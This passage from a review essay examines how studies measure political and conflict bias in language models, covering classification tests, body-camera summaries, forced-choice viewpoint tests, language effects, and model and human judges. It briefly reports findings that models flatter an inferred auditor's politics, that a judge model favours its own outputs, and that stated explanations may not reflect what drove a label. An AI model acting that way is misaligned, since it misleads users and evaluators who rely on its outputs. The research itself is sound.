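Muki and Owolabi tested whether models favour one side by comparing events involving state forces with events involving other armed groups. For each model, they calculated the *statistical parity difference*, which is the share of state events labelled as violence against civilians minus the same share for non-state events. It was negative for every model in both countries, meaning that the models applied this label less often to state events. The largest gap was −0.364, for Llama in Nigeria. Muki and Owolabi conclude that the models treat state forces as more legitimate "in identical tactical contexts".

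The statistical parity difference can't establish that, because the contexts weren't identical. Suppose the coders classified 12 of 100 army events and 44 of 100 militia events as attacks on civilians. A model that reproduced every label would still have a statistical parity difference of −0.32.

Something close to this happened with AfroConfliLLAMA, which had a difference of −0.317 in Nigeria although it labeled 97 percent of 1,000 events correctly. Each group had 500 events, so each of the 30 errors could change a group's rate by at most 0.2 percentage points, and all 30 together could explain at most 6 of the 31.7 points. The other 25.7 or more were already in the reference labels and might reflect what the groups did, what the news reported or how the coders classified it.

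A better test compares only events that have the same reference label. The true positive rate is the share of real attacks on civilians that a model labels correctly, and the false positive rate is the share of other events that it wrongly labels as attacks on civilians. The table shows the rate for state actors minus the rate for non-state actors, and asterisks mark significant differences in the true and false positive rates.

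| Model, in Nigeria | Statistical parity difference | Difference in true positive rate | Difference in false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | −0.323 | −0.225* | −0.053* |
| Llama | −0.364 | 0.000 | −0.177* |
| OLMo | −0.327 | −0.125* | −0.073* |
| Gemma | −0.182 | −0.012 | +0.026 |
| AfroConfliLLAMA | −0.317 | −0.066* | −0.008 |
| AfroConfliBERT | −0.307 | −0.040 | −0.006 |

Mistral identified attacks on civilians 22.5 points less often when state forces had committed them. Llama identified them equally often for state forces and non-state groups, but its rate of false accusations was 17.7 points higher for non-state groups. These differences are much stronger grounds for concern than the first column. Gemma, which leaned most towards condemnation, showed no significant difference on either measure in either country, so its errors seem to have affected both groups similarly.

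In Cameroon, Mistral and OLMo again made more false accusations against non-state groups, but OLMo also recognised state attacks 8.9 points more often than non-state ones. AfroConfliBERT, by contrast, made more false accusations against state forces, with a false positive rate 8.4 points higher than for non-state groups.

The false positive rates also have a weakness, because "other events" range from battles to looting and arrests. Llama labelled several cases of looting by militants as violence against civilians. If militants loot more often and police make more arrests, part of Llama's gap could come from these different events rather than from how it treats each group. Swapping the actor while keeping the rest of the report the same would help separate the two explanations, but the study's swaps mostly exchanged one state term for another, such as "military" for "security forces".

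### Adding a condemning phrase

The study also tested how much a few added words could change a model's label. As a control, Muki and Owolabi measured how often labels changed after trivial edits, such as replacing "Monday" with "Tuesday".

| Added phrase | Country | Cases | Labels changed | Changed by trivial edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "violating human rights" | Cameroon | 6 | 66.7% | 12.2% |
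| "using excessive force" | Cameroon | 114 | 14.9% | 12.2% |
| "using excessive force" | Nigeria | 114 | 19.3% | 4.4% |
| "unprovoked" | Nigeria | 114 | 21.1% | 4.4% |

The most striking figure, 66.7 percent, represents four label changes in six cases, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 22 to 96 percent. The six cases are probably one event that all six models classified. The Nigerian results are much stronger evidence. OLMo accounted for a good part of them. It changed its label in 34.2 percent of cases with a condemning phrase, compared with 7.9 percent for AfroConfliBERT.

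The rates count any change of label, including one from "protest" to "riot", so they don't show that the phrases pushed models towards condemnation. Some changes may also be reasonable. "Unprovoked" expresses disapproval, but it also implies something about who started the violence, which a careful human coder might take into account.

When one of Llama's labels changed in the Cameroon tests, its stated reason also changed in 97.7 percent of cases but referred to the added words in only 18.2 percent. A model's explanation may therefore not reveal what led it to choose a harsher reading.

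### Where reference labels are weakest

Muki and Owolabi ran the phrase tests only on events they scored as low in ambiguity. This was sensible because a changed label on a clear event is more likely to be a model error. But the large shifts in the emergency-call audit all came from ambiguous calls, so testing only clear events could miss the cases where wording matters most.

Their ambiguity score also depends mainly on the models. The models' disagreement and reported confidence make up 80 percent of the score, and features of the text make up the rest. If all the models confidently misread an event in the same way, the event would probably count as clear.

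Testing ambiguous events instead makes the reference labels less dependable. In one case from Cameroon, soldiers shot and killed a man they mistook for a separatist. The reference label is "violence against civilians", but Mistral and OLMo chose "battle". By the study's definition, both models excused an attack on a civilian. But the reference label requires deliberate harm to non-combatants, and the soldiers apparently thought they were shooting at a fighter. It isn't obvious whether "deliberate" should cover a mistake about who the victim was.

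In a Nigerian case, gunmen killed a police orderly and abducted a judge and a driver. The reference label is "battle", but five of the six models, including both fine-tuned ones, labelled the event violence against civilians. The study counts this as wrongful condemnation, although many readers would agree with the five models.

Rules in the codebook may explain such labels. ACLED avoids counting an event twice by ranking its categories, with battles at the top. When civilians die in crossfire, the coders record a single battle and include the deaths in its total. This is reasonable for a database, but the label "battle" doesn't mean that nobody did anything wrong.

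The database's reputation is also disputed. Muki and Owolabi call it a gold standard, citing a 2023 article by Raleigh, Kishi and Linke. Öberg (2025), writing for the Uppsala Conflict Data Program, argues that what appears to be the same article makes misleading comparisons based on factual errors about the other datasets. Uppsala has an interest in the matter because it is a rival, and the excerpted objections are about comparisons between datasets, not the labels for these particular events.

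Scoring readings against a single label is difficult when events are ambiguous. Coders are most likely to agree, and to be right, when the record leaves little doubt. When an event is ambiguous, the label may depend on a rule that another team would have written differently, and a model can be marked wrong for a reading that the record allows. Comparing models with the range of human readings would avoid forcing one answer, but it would also change what counts as an error.

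There are two more reasons not to apply these results directly to summaries. The four general models have only 3 to 7 billion parameters, far fewer than leading chatbots are thought to have. They also had to choose a category, whereas a model summarizing an event can write "soldiers shot a man they had mistaken for a separatist" and leave the classification to the reader.

### Claims that the evidence doesn't support

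Researchers can instead check whether the record supports each claim in a model's account, which doesn't require knowing which reading is true. The silent video of the march supports "an officer and a protester collided." It doesn't support "the officer shoved her," because other people block the view of his arms. That claim would remain unsupported by the video even if footage from a second camera later proved it true.

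In *From Weapons to Events*, Mustafa and Husain (2026) used this approach on police body-camera footage. They collected 27 public recordings from 16 British police forces, 118 minutes in all, and compared four AI systems that process both video and sound. Each system transcribed the speech and listed the events it detected, with start and end times and the roles of the people involved. GPT-5 then sorted the events into 16 types, such as Taser use or an assault on an officer, without adding or removing any.

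Another model, Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro, judged whether the recording supported each event. It counted an event as unsupported if the event was missing from the recording, badly mistimed, too specific, impossible to verify, or a repeat of another event.

| System | Unsupported events | Speech attributed to the wrong role | Event detection score (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mustafa and Husain's hybrid system | 13.6% | 27.7% | 63.1 |
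| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14.2% | 30.8% | 60.6 |
| Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus | 21.7% | 36.2% | 52.0 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano Omni | 29.5% | 47.6% | 49.7 |

The F1 score combines the share of annotated events that a system found with the share of its reported events that matched an annotated one. It is useful here because a system could lower its unsupported rate by reporting very few events. That doesn't seem to have happened, since the systems with the fewest unsupported events also had the best detection scores.

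To check the judge, two people labelled 100 of the reported events without knowing which system had produced them or what the judge had decided. The judge agreed with their final labels on 96 (kappa = 0.90). It accepted only one of the 25 events that they considered unsupported, but with so few cases, the true rate of such mistakes could be as high as one in five. They found 15 of those 25 clearly unsupported, 5 partly supported and 5 too uncertain to decide, so a figure like 13.6 percent doesn't mean that a system invented 13.6 percent of its events.

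Even with that allowance, these systems asserted more than the footage showed. The three general-purpose models did so despite instructions to report uncertainty instead of guessing and not to infer intent or guilt. An ordinary request for a summary lacks these instructions and might produce more unsupported claims, but Mustafa and Husain didn't test this. Their sample is also small and unusual, since 24 of the 27 recordings came from news outlets, and they ran each system only once.

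Mustafa and Husain don't establish whether the unsupported claims tended to excuse or condemn. They point out that an invented act of aggression would harm a suspect and an invented use of force would harm an officer, but they don't count how often each occurred. Speech errors could matter just as much, since a threat attributed to the wrong person changes who appears to be the aggressor. Detection was worst in the three recordings dominated by shouting or crowd noise, with F1 scores between 37.8 and 49.7. A protest march is likely to sound similar.

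A follow-up could sort the unsupported claims by whom they make look worse. Suppose a system made 40 unsupported claims about encounters between police officers and members of the public. If 30 added aggression by a member of the public and 10 added force by an officer, that would be evidence of bias in favour of the police, even if nobody established what had happened in the encounters.

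## Whose account do models adopt when sources disagree?

Many ambiguous events reach a model as rival accounts. After the march, the police might say that the protester walked into an officer, while the organisers might say that the officer shoved her. A model that summarises both statements can report who claimed what, or it can present one side's version as fact and mention the other only as a denial. Making a model choose between the accounts is the quickest way to find out which one it favours.

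### Choosing between two accounts

*Geopolitical biases in LLMs* (Salnikov, Korzh and colleagues, 2025) gave four models 109 events from historical conflicts between the US, the UK, China and the Soviet Union. Each event came with a neutral description and two viewpoints, one from each country involved. For the Greek Civil War, the American viewpoint presents US aid as a defence of Greek democracy, and the Soviet viewpoint presents it as interference in another people's affairs. The model had to choose which viewpoint was correct, or answer that both were equally correct or that both were wrong or misleading.

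In 14 of the events, the two countries were the US and China. The researchers ran each event three times, which gave 42 answers per model.

| Model | US view | Chinese view | Both wrong | Both equally correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 81.0% | 19.0% | 0% | 0% |
| GigaChat-Max | 71.4% | 14.3% | 0% | 14.3% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 31.0% | 21.4% | 9.5% | 38.1% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 28.6% | 23.8% | 4.8% | 42.9% |

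GPT-4o-mini and Llama 4 Maverick both come from American companies, but one always took a side and the other most often called the two views equally correct. The other two models didn't favour their home countries either. Qwen, which is Chinese, chose the US view slightly more often than the Chinese one. GigaChat, which is Russian, chose the American view 64 percent of the time and the Soviet view 28 percent in the events between the US and the Soviet Union.

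The sample is small. If a model's three answers about an event usually agree, the 81 percent figure is based on about 14 independent observations, and the 95 percent confidence interval runs from roughly 50 to 95 percent. Choosing the US view also isn't necessarily an error, because the events have no reference labels and one account may be better supported. Language models drafted some of the texts and the researchers revised them, so one side's text may be more persuasive.

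*Defending against LLM Propaganda* (Ortu, Yook and colleagues, 2025) introduces a dataset that avoids part of this problem. It pairs a factual account with a revisionist one for each of 500 contested events from 45 countries, so choosing the revisionist account is a mistake. But this method works only when someone can tell which account is factual, so it can't be used for many ambiguous events.

Asking models to be fair made little difference. When Salnikov and colleagues added a sentence requesting an answer "unbiased and free from reliance on stereotypes", GPT-4o-mini chose the US view in 83.3 percent of cases, one more answer than without the request. GigaChat's share fell from 71.4 to 66.7 percent. Llama changed the most, with "equally correct" rising from 42.9 to 52.4 percent. The models do respond to instructions, since all four chose the Chinese view at least 92 percent of the time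 when told to answer as a Chinese patriot. The request for fairness may have failed because it doesn't specify which answer would be fair, so a model that already treats the American account as correct has no reason to change its answer.

### Names and content

When police and organisers give conflicting accounts of a march, a model may favour the police statement because of its content or because it is attributed to the police. Researchers can test which by swapping the labels on the two statements. A model that relies on content will still favour the same text, while one that relies on the label will switch to the organisers' text, now attributed to the police.

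Salnikov and colleagues tried this with country labels, after a separate test with correct labels. The table gives each model's most common answer for the US–China events.

| Model | No labels | Correct labels | Swapped labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | US view (81%) | US view (71%) | Both wrong (43%) |
| GigaChat-Max | US view (71%) | Both equally correct (62%) | "China" (43%) |
| Qwen2.5 72B | Both equally correct (38%) | Both equally correct (62%) | Both wrong (67%) |
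| Llama 4 Maverick | Both equally correct (43%) | US view (38%) | Both wrong (76%) |

Correct labels made GigaChat and Qwen more even-handed but had no such effect on Llama. With swapped labels, three of the models mostly rejected both texts. This is reasonable because the swap can make a text false. In the Greek example, the text labelled as Soviet would explain why the United States considered its own aid necessary. A "both wrong" answer may be a response to such a mismatch, in which case it is not evidence of either kind of preference.

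GigaChat's 43 percent result is harder to interpret, because the published table doesn't show whether "China" means the text written from the Chinese viewpoint or the text with the Chinese label. If it means the viewpoint, GigaChat followed the American label, which was now on that text. If it means the label, GigaChat stayed with the American content.

A cleaner test would use statements that either side could have made. For example, either the police or the organisers could say "The crowd surged and the two collided", so swapping the attribution would change only the speaker.

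### Writing from a perspective

In *Who Holds the Pen?*, Lamia, Hossain and Khan (2025) studied free-text descriptions of events. People who want to know what happened rarely give a model four options to choose from. The researchers collected 197 events from 2000 to early 2025 and had GPT-4o describe each one twice, as someone directly affected and as someone more distant. Writing about the Illinois governor's 2003 decision to commute 167 death sentences, the model described justice as "erased" when it took the role of a victim's relative, and praised the governor's moral courage when it took the role of a criminal justice advocate.

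The researchers compared the paired accounts on several measures, three of which matter here:

- *Exaggeration* is how far a text leans towards language typical of the assigned person and away from language typical of the event. It averaged 0.458 for the directly affected people and 0.384 for the others.
- *Contradiction* is another model's estimate of the probability that one account contradicts the other. It averaged only 0.07 but reached 0.83, and the highest scores came mostly from military, political and moral disputes.
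- *Passivity* is the number of passive subjects per active subject. It was 0.025 higher on average for the directly affected people, but the difference between paired accounts ranged from −0.485 to 0.614.

The difference in exaggeration is the best supported of these results. Lamia and colleagues also report that average contradiction is significantly above zero, but a probability can't be negative, so almost any collection of texts would give that result. In the Illinois example, the two speakers disagree about whether the decision was right, not about what the governor did. The average difference in passivity is too small to support much of a conclusion about a typical event.

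The study's main limitation for finding a default reading is that the researchers assigned the perspectives. GPT-4o can evidently write either account, but that doesn't show which one it would write unprompted. The researchers also requested plain descriptions of the events, and a classifier could tell these from the directly affected accounts with 92.3 percent accuracy and from the more distant accounts with 94.9 percent. If the plain descriptions leaned toward one perspective, that perspective would be harder to tell apart from them, as in Vijay and colleagues' comparison of neutral and partisan summaries. The two figures are too close to show a lean, and first-person wording probably made both kinds of account easy to identify anyway.

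### The language of the question

Users can also supply a perspective unintentionally through the language they ask in. In *How user language affects conflict fatality estimates in ChatGPT*, Steinert and Kazenwadel (2025) asked GPT-3.5 in Hebrew and in Arabic how many people had died in each of 50 Israeli airstrikes on Palestinian targets. They did the same in Turkish and Kurdish for 50 Turkish airstrikes on Kurdish targets and repeated every question 50 times. The estimates were 34 percent lower in Hebrew than in Arabic and 33 percent lower in Turkish than in Kurdish.

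The model was also more likely to deny that the attack had happened, or to describe a different one, when asked in the attacker's language. When the researchers asked in Turkish about Turkish airstrikes, many answers reversed who attacked whom by instead describing 13 Turks who died in a cave after the PKK, a Kurdish armed group, abducted them.

The researchers also asked a more open question, "What happened in the Israeli airstrike", specifying a date and place. The Arabic answers mentioned killed children six times as often as the Hebrew ones, and civilian casualties more than twice as often. The Hebrew answers used the word "terrorist" over six times as often as the Arabic ones. Details like these affect who seems at fault, since an attack seems indiscriminate if it killed children and justified if it killed terrorists.

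Steinert and Kazenwadel's check against the news suggests that GPT-3.5 does not simply repeat what each side says. Arabic news reports gave death tolls close to those in a conflict database that draws largely on international media. GPT-3.5's estimates were well above the news figures in both languages, so the lower Hebrew estimates were on average closer to the reported tolls. The researchers suspect that the model confused individual airstrikes with deadlier, better-known ones, which get more coverage in the language of the people attacked.

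A small repeat with GPT-4, using ten airstrikes from each conflict, found the same pattern. Chupilkin (2026), in *Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models*, tested much newer models on a different task. GPT 5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash rated ten pro-Russian and ten pro-Ukrainian statements about the war in Ukraine, in 112 languages. The score is

balance = average agreement with pro-Russian statements − average agreement with pro-Ukrainian statements

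on a scale from −100 to 100. It was −70 in Ukrainian and −45 in Russian, so the models favoured the Ukrainian side in both languages, but much less strongly in Russian. Countries whose languages produced relatively more Russia-leaning scores also tended to have more favourable public views of Russia (r = 0.57 across 35 countries).

The score closest to zero was −27, in Sango, an official language of the Central African Republic. Chupilkin points out that the country has military ties with Russia. But a model that understands Sango poorly would give more random ratings, which would also pull the balance towards zero. Poor comprehension is a much less likely explanation for the scores in Russian or in Mandarin (−43). Language therefore still affects recent models' ratings, although Chupilkin didn't test death tolls.

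Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models*, similarly found that nine models, including GPT-5, tended to support the side whose language the question used. Salnikov and colleagues translated their own prompts and called the resulting changes marginal, but their results look less stable than that. For the US–China events, switching from English to Chinese lowered GPT-4o-mini's share of answers for the US view by about 21 percentage points and raised Qwen's by about as much. Each change amounts to three events out of 14, too few to establish whether the prompt's language affects the answers.

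Language might matter less in their test, though, because their prompts contained both accounts, whereas GPT-3.5 had to rely on what it had learned about the airstrikes in training, and coverage of them differs between languages. If this is the explanation, a model that summarises documents should depend less on the user's language than one that answers from memory.

### Summaries of mixed sources

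In *When Bigger Isn't Better*, Huang, Maab and Yamagishi (2026) had 13 open models summarise groups of news articles about the same event. The articles came from outlets that AllSides, a media-rating site, places on the left, in the centre or on the right. In one test, each group contained equal numbers of all three, and a classifier estimated the political leaning of the summaries. The researchers expected a third of the output to lean each way. Depending on the model, the centre's share was between 4.1 and 22.3 percent, and the right's was between 37.5 and 65.6 percent.

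Expecting a third is questionable, however, because it assumes that the classifier would score the articles themselves as one third centrist. If it recognised only one centrist article in five and never mistook a partisan article for a centrist one, even the original articles, pasted together unchanged, would score about 7 percent centrist. Running the classifier on the articles, as the studies of source-to-summary shift do, would give a better baseline. The AllSides labels also describe whole outlets, so an article from a centrist outlet may lean left or right.

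Merging articles could lower the centre's share even if the classifier were perfect. A centrist article may consist mostly of facts that the other two also report. Once a summary combines the duplicates, much of the remaining material will be claims that only the left or the right made. A summary that scores as partisan could then still contain every fact in the centrist article.

Equal shares may not be a good goal. If two of three articles about the march repeat the same police statement, the police account still has only one source. If one outlet prints an accusation that the evidence contradicts, giving that accusation a third of the summary would be false balance.

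The differences between models are more informative than their distance from a third, because the same classifier scored them all. Gemma 3 27B's output was 65.6 percent right-leaning and 25.1 percent left-leaning, while Qwen2.5 1.5B's was 39.4 and 54.1 percent. These two models can't both have matched the correct split, whatever it is, unless the classifier makes different errors on each model's writing.

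### Who gets left out of a debate

Cunningham, Cross and Greene (2025), in *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries*, measured how well summaries preserved each speaker's contribution, which avoided the need for an ideal political split. Five models summarised 50 European Parliament debates from 2005 and 2006, containing 1,242 speeches. Another model then extracted what each summary attributed to each speaker, and the researchers compared this with the original speech.

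Comparing speaker by speaker matters because ordinary similarity scores change little when a summary swaps who said what. In an invented debate about spending money on doughnuts, a faithful summary scored 0.79. Reversing the positions of the supporter and the opponent lowered the score only to 0.72, still above the 0.62 for a legitimate paraphrase. When the researchers scored each speaker separately, the faithful summary got 0.77, the paraphrase 0.56 and the reversed summary 0.50. In a summary of the march, the same kind of reversal would say that the officer admitted to a shove and the protester denied it.

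Speaking order strongly affected how well the models represented each speaker. When they received a whole debate at once, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5 represented early speakers best, while Gemma 3 and Phi-4 favoured late speakers and left out many in the middle entirely. GPT-5 was least affected by speaking order. Telling the models to give all speakers equal attention didn't fix this bias, but having them summarise each speech separately before combining the results reduced it substantially.

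If one party usually speaks early, a model that favours early speakers will appear to favour that party. Speaking order can also hide a party bias. For example, a model might include 60 percent of left-wing speakers and 40 percent of right-wing ones if it used the whole debate. If it ignores nine speeches in ten because of when they were given, those rates fall to 6 and 4 percent, and the gap shrinks from 20 points to 2.

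Cunningham and colleagues adjusted for speaking order throughout, but they detected Phi-4's preference for left-of-centre parties only in the summaries it built up from individual speeches. The Claude models showed a similar preference, but the party comparison didn't adjust for the speaker's language. The Claude models also represented speakers of other languages less faithfully than English speakers, so a party could have scored lower because it had few English speakers.

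The party gap arose mainly because the summaries included more of what left-of-centre speakers had said, rather than because they misstated what the others had said. Leaving out more of what some speakers said can favour one reading of an event even when every sentence is accurate.

Huang and colleagues, by contrast, found no significant effect from changing which outlets' articles came first. Their groups of articles averaged about four articles and stayed under 5,000 words, while the parliamentary debates averaged 25 speeches. Order probably matters more in long inputs, so anyone testing summaries of a court file or a long message thread should vary the order.

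### Does a forced choice predict a summary?

Forced choices are easy to count because nobody has to interpret any prose. The objection to them goes back to *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (2024), by Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues, which examines the Political Compass Test, a questionnaire that places people on left–right and libertarian–authoritarian scales. Salnikov and colleagues cite the paper for the point that a model's results on such tests are unstable, because they depend on how the questions are phrased and on forcing the model to choose.

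Later evidence supports the point about phrasing. Alali and colleagues asked nine models about 24 political issues, then added arguments, reversed the questions or changed the language. The model's stance stayed the same under every variation in 118 of the 216 model-issue pairs and changed at least once in the other 98 (45 percent). Grok-3-mini changed its stance on 5 issues and Mistral-7B on 19.

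Even simple paraphrases of a question could change a model's answer. On the Kashmir dispute, eight of the nine models gave conflicting answers to three versions of the same direct question. The researchers used the majority answer, so the published result for seven of those eight is "India". On the war in Ukraine, only two models gave conflicting answers. A forced choice may therefore be a fair guide to a model's position on some disputes and nearly worthless on others, and researchers can't tell which without asking in several ways.

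The format of the answer matters too. Steinert and Kazenwadel told GPT-3.5 that it was an expert in quantitative military history because, with an ordinary instruction such as "You are a helpful assistant", too many answers gave no exact death toll. Their estimates therefore describe what the model produced when prompted to give a figure, which is not what many users would have seen. The answers to open questions leaned in the same direction as the numbers, which is reassuring, but only they showed how differently the model described the victims.

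A list of options also tends to leave out what a good summary would do. For example, "Washington called the aid a defence of democracy, and Moscow called it interference" reports both views without choosing one or claiming that they are equally correct. A model that always writes sentences like this could still choose the US view 81 percent of the time when it has to pick one. A model that answers "equally correct" might also write summaries that state one side's account as fact and mention the other only at the end.

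None of these studies had the same model both choose between two accounts and summarise them. Researchers could test this with the existing 109 events by requesting many plain summaries of each pair of viewpoints and recording which account came first, how much space it got, and whether the summary attributed its claims or stated them as fact. If the models that chose the US view most often also stated American claims as fact most often, researchers could use the quicker forced-choice test instead of reading summaries. If not, the forced-choice test would measure only which account a model endorses when forced to choose.

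## What makes a measurement of default readings trustworthy?

Free-text summaries are closer to what users see than forced choices, but they require more decisions from the researcher, who has to choose a zero point, a scorer and a prompt. Each choice can make the model appear to have a lean it doesn't have, or hide a real one.

### The baseline

A lean is a distance from zero, and different studies use different zeros.

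| Baseline | A summary scores zero if it | What the baseline brings with it |
|---|---|---|
| Source article | has the same slant as the article | The article's own frame |
| Human summaries | reads the event as human writers did | The writers' habits and house style |
| Wikipedia | matches the encyclopedia's account | The emphasis of the sources its editors trust |
| Midpoint between two parties | is equally close to both | The parties' positions in one country at one time |

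Human-written summaries and articles that follow Wikipedia's neutrality policy can also contain frames. In Pastorino and Moosavi's jury study, even the human-written summaries were often framed. Wikipedia's policy asks editors to cover views in proportion to their prominence in reliable published sources, so if most newspapers printed only the police statement about a march, the article would mostly give the police account.

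Political midpoints also move. Rozado compared models' text with two-word terms that Democrats or Republicans in Congress use disproportionately often. When a party changes its position, a model can seem to drift without changing. *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left-wing bias?* gives the example of tariffs. Most Republicans used to cite the evidence against tariffs, so a model that still does now looks further left.

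The same answers can even count as left-leaning against one midpoint and right-leaning against another. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) told six models that a conservative Republican was asking the questions. All six then answered partisan survey questions more like Republican respondents than Democratic ones, but GPT-4o still scored left of centre on the Political Compass Test.

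Researchers can report results against several baselines, or use a control that doesn't need a political centre. In *Poli-Bias*, Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues (2026) wrote 61 hypothetical violations of international law and swapped which country was the aggressor and which the target. A judge scored from 0 to 15 how differently a model treated the two versions. Some differences would appear whichever countries were involved, so the researchers included fictional countries and pairs with no recent conflict, such as France and Germany. All seven models treated countries in conflict or tension less evenly than these controls, by 0.50 to 2.11 points. A study of summaries could include invented political movements as controls.

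### The judge

Scoring thousands of summaries by hand is expensive, so most researchers use a model judge, which may have its own slant. Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, had 26 models rate about 1,000 news articles from −3 (far left) to +3 (far right), based on the headline and opening paragraph. On average, the ratings were 0.26 points further left than the reference labels. The models correctly identified 19.2 percent of the far-left articles but only 2.1 percent of the far-right ones. Some of these apparent errors may be reasonable ratings, because the labels, like those in Huang and colleagues' study, largely describe whole outlets rather than individual articles.

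Choosing a judge model with centrist opinions may not reduce labelling errors. Sakhawat and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.065) between a model's answers to economic questions on political tests and its errors in labelling economic news.

Judges can agree closely and still be inaccurate. *PoliticsBench* (2026) used three judges from different companies, and their agreement was high (kappa of 0.84 to 0.91). On a scale where positive numbers mean left-leaning, they gave a left-wing answer an average of 50.1, a right-wing answer −62.3, and a deliberately balanced answer 15.5. Either the judges all score neutral answers as left-leaning or the balanced answer wasn't quite balanced, and we can't tell which from a single answer.

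Judges can also rely on the wrong features of a text. Chatterjee (2026), in *Does Topic Sentiment Cause Perceived Ideology?*, compared the ideology labels that human experts and models gave to 9,830 articles. The study estimated how far the label moved when an article's sentiment towards Donald Trump rose from the 25th to the 75th percentile. A move of one category, such as from "centre" to "right", counts as one unit.

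| Who labelled the articles | Shift to the right |
|---|---|
| Human experts | 0.135 |
| GPT-4o-mini, fine-tuned | 0.158 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.255 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.316 |

The human estimate is uncertain, with a confidence interval that just includes zero. The sentiment scores also came from Llama, which may have inflated Llama's figure. Still, the pattern held across several partisan topics, where the models without fine-tuning showed effects two to three times as large as the human ones. A judge that depends this heavily on tone could exaggerate the difference between an angry summary and a calm one, even if both blame the officer equally.

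Even impartial judges may disagree about how much asymmetry counts as bias. In *Refusal Is Not Scored* (2026), four judges checked the same responses for nationality bias. The disparity in flag rates was 2.38 to 1 for one judge and 4.96 to 1 for another, although the second figure has a very wide confidence interval. The other two judges flagged nearly everything, so their ratios were close to 1 and are not evidence of equal treatment.

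Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a similar disagreement. The company sent six models 1,350 pairs of requests from opposing political perspectives, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded whether the answers in each pair were equally helpful. In a check on part of the data, GPT-5 gave the same grade on 92 percent of pairs, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed on 85 percent. The two models' grades differed most on Llama 4. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes graded answers as equally helpful when one of them was only a remark that the issue was complex, and Claude did not. Judges would disagree in the same way about a summary stating only that "an incident occurred" at the march.

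Hall, in *AI's Political Architecture*, objects to companies using their own models as judges, and reports that models' grades often differ from Americans' perceptions. In Anthropic's test, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 scored slightly higher than the Claude models, so the ranking showed no obvious favouritism. But self-preference does occur, as *CyclicJudge* (2026) found on one benchmark, where Claude Sonnet 4.6 was harsh on every other model and generous only to itself. Gemini 3 Flash was the most lenient judge on one benchmark and among the harshest on another, so you can't tell from one task how strict a judge will be on the next.

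The main remedy is to have people score a few hundred summaries from the actual study and compare the judge's scores with theirs. *Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026) recommends checking errors separately for each category. If only 10 percent of summaries leave the event open, a judge that never labels a summary as open could still be 90 percent accurate. Human scores can also be hard to match. In *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026), the average of three model judges correlated only moderately (0.626) with people's ratings of political answers.

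Several cheaper precautions help too:

- Use a judge from a different company than the model it scores.
- Hide the names of the model and the actor. *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that a text's stated source can change a judge's evaluation, although hiding country names made little difference to Abboud and colleagues' scores.
- When a judge compares two texts, run the comparison in both orders.
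- Balance the examples in the judge's prompt. Ahmad and Ahmed J. (2026), in *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt*, gave a judge of answers about videos too many examples of acceptable answers, and its acceptance rate rose by 20 to 30 percentage points. Too many examples of rejected answers caused no matching fall.
- Count refusals separately. If a model declines to summarise one side's marches, scoring only the summaries it did write will miss this.

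### The human raters

Human scores have problems of their own, because people's sympathies affect what they see. In *The Hostile Media Phenomenon*, Vallone, Ross and Lepper (1985) showed 144 Stanford students the same 36 minutes of American television news about the 1982 massacre of civilians by militiamen in two Beirut refugee camps. Much of the coverage concerned Israel's responsibility.

| | Pro-Israeli students (68) | Neutral students (49) | Pro-Arab students (27) |
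|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment of Israel (1 = biased against, 5 = fair, 9 = biased in favour) | 2.9 | 3.8 | 6.7 |
| Favourable references to Israel | 16% | 19% | 42% |
| Unfavourable references to Israel | 57% | 54% | 26% |
| Neutral viewers expected to become more negative to Israel | 68% | 65% | 37% |

Each side thought the same programmes favoured the other, which is known as the *hostile media effect*. Vallone and colleagues identified two causes. Partisans who believe the facts favour their side will see even balanced coverage as unfair. The two sides also perceived or remembered the content differently, as their estimates of favourable and unfavourable references show. Both sides still saw some bias after the researchers adjusted for these differences in perceived content, so both causes seem to matter.

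The neutral students' ratings may not be a reliable zero point for measuring bias. Their average was closer to that of the pro-Israeli students, but Vallone and colleagues advise against concluding from this that the coverage was biased against Israel. Americans generally favoured Israel at the time, so students who called themselves neutral may have leaned that way without realising it. The neutral students who knew more about the conflict gave ratings about midway between those of the two sides.

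Earlier pilot studies with articles about the 1980 US presidential election found no general tendency to see hostile bias, but few participants felt strongly about either candidate. A study of protest summaries should therefore include both raters who sympathise with the marchers and raters who sympathise with the police, and report the two groups' scores separately. It may also help to ask "Does this summary imply that the officer meant to push her?" instead of "Is this summary fair?" A rater can reread a single sentence to answer the more specific question, whereas the students had to estimate from memory how often half an hour of television had mentioned Israel favourably.

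In 2025, the political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall measured slant by how people perceived it. They asked 24 models from eight companies 30 political questions, then showed Americans pairs of anonymised answers to compare. Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) reports 180,126 evaluations by 10,007 people, or about 18 per person.

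*Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) reports that people saw nearly all of the models' answers to 18 of the 30 questions as left-leaning. Republicans perceived a left-leaning slant in the models of all eight companies, and Democrats perceived one in the models of seven. The perceived slant was four times as strong for OpenAI's models as for Google's, which were on average statistically indistinguishable from neutral. When the researchers prompted models to be neutral, people rated the answers as less biased and of higher quality.

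Democrats and Republicans mostly agreed on the direction of the slant and differed on the amount. If the hostile media effect explained these results, Democrats should have seen a slant to the right, so the raters' own politics can't account for the whole finding. The ranking of companies was less stable. When the researchers repeated the study with models available in late summer 2025, Grok replaced OpenAI's models as the most left-leaning, according to Hall.

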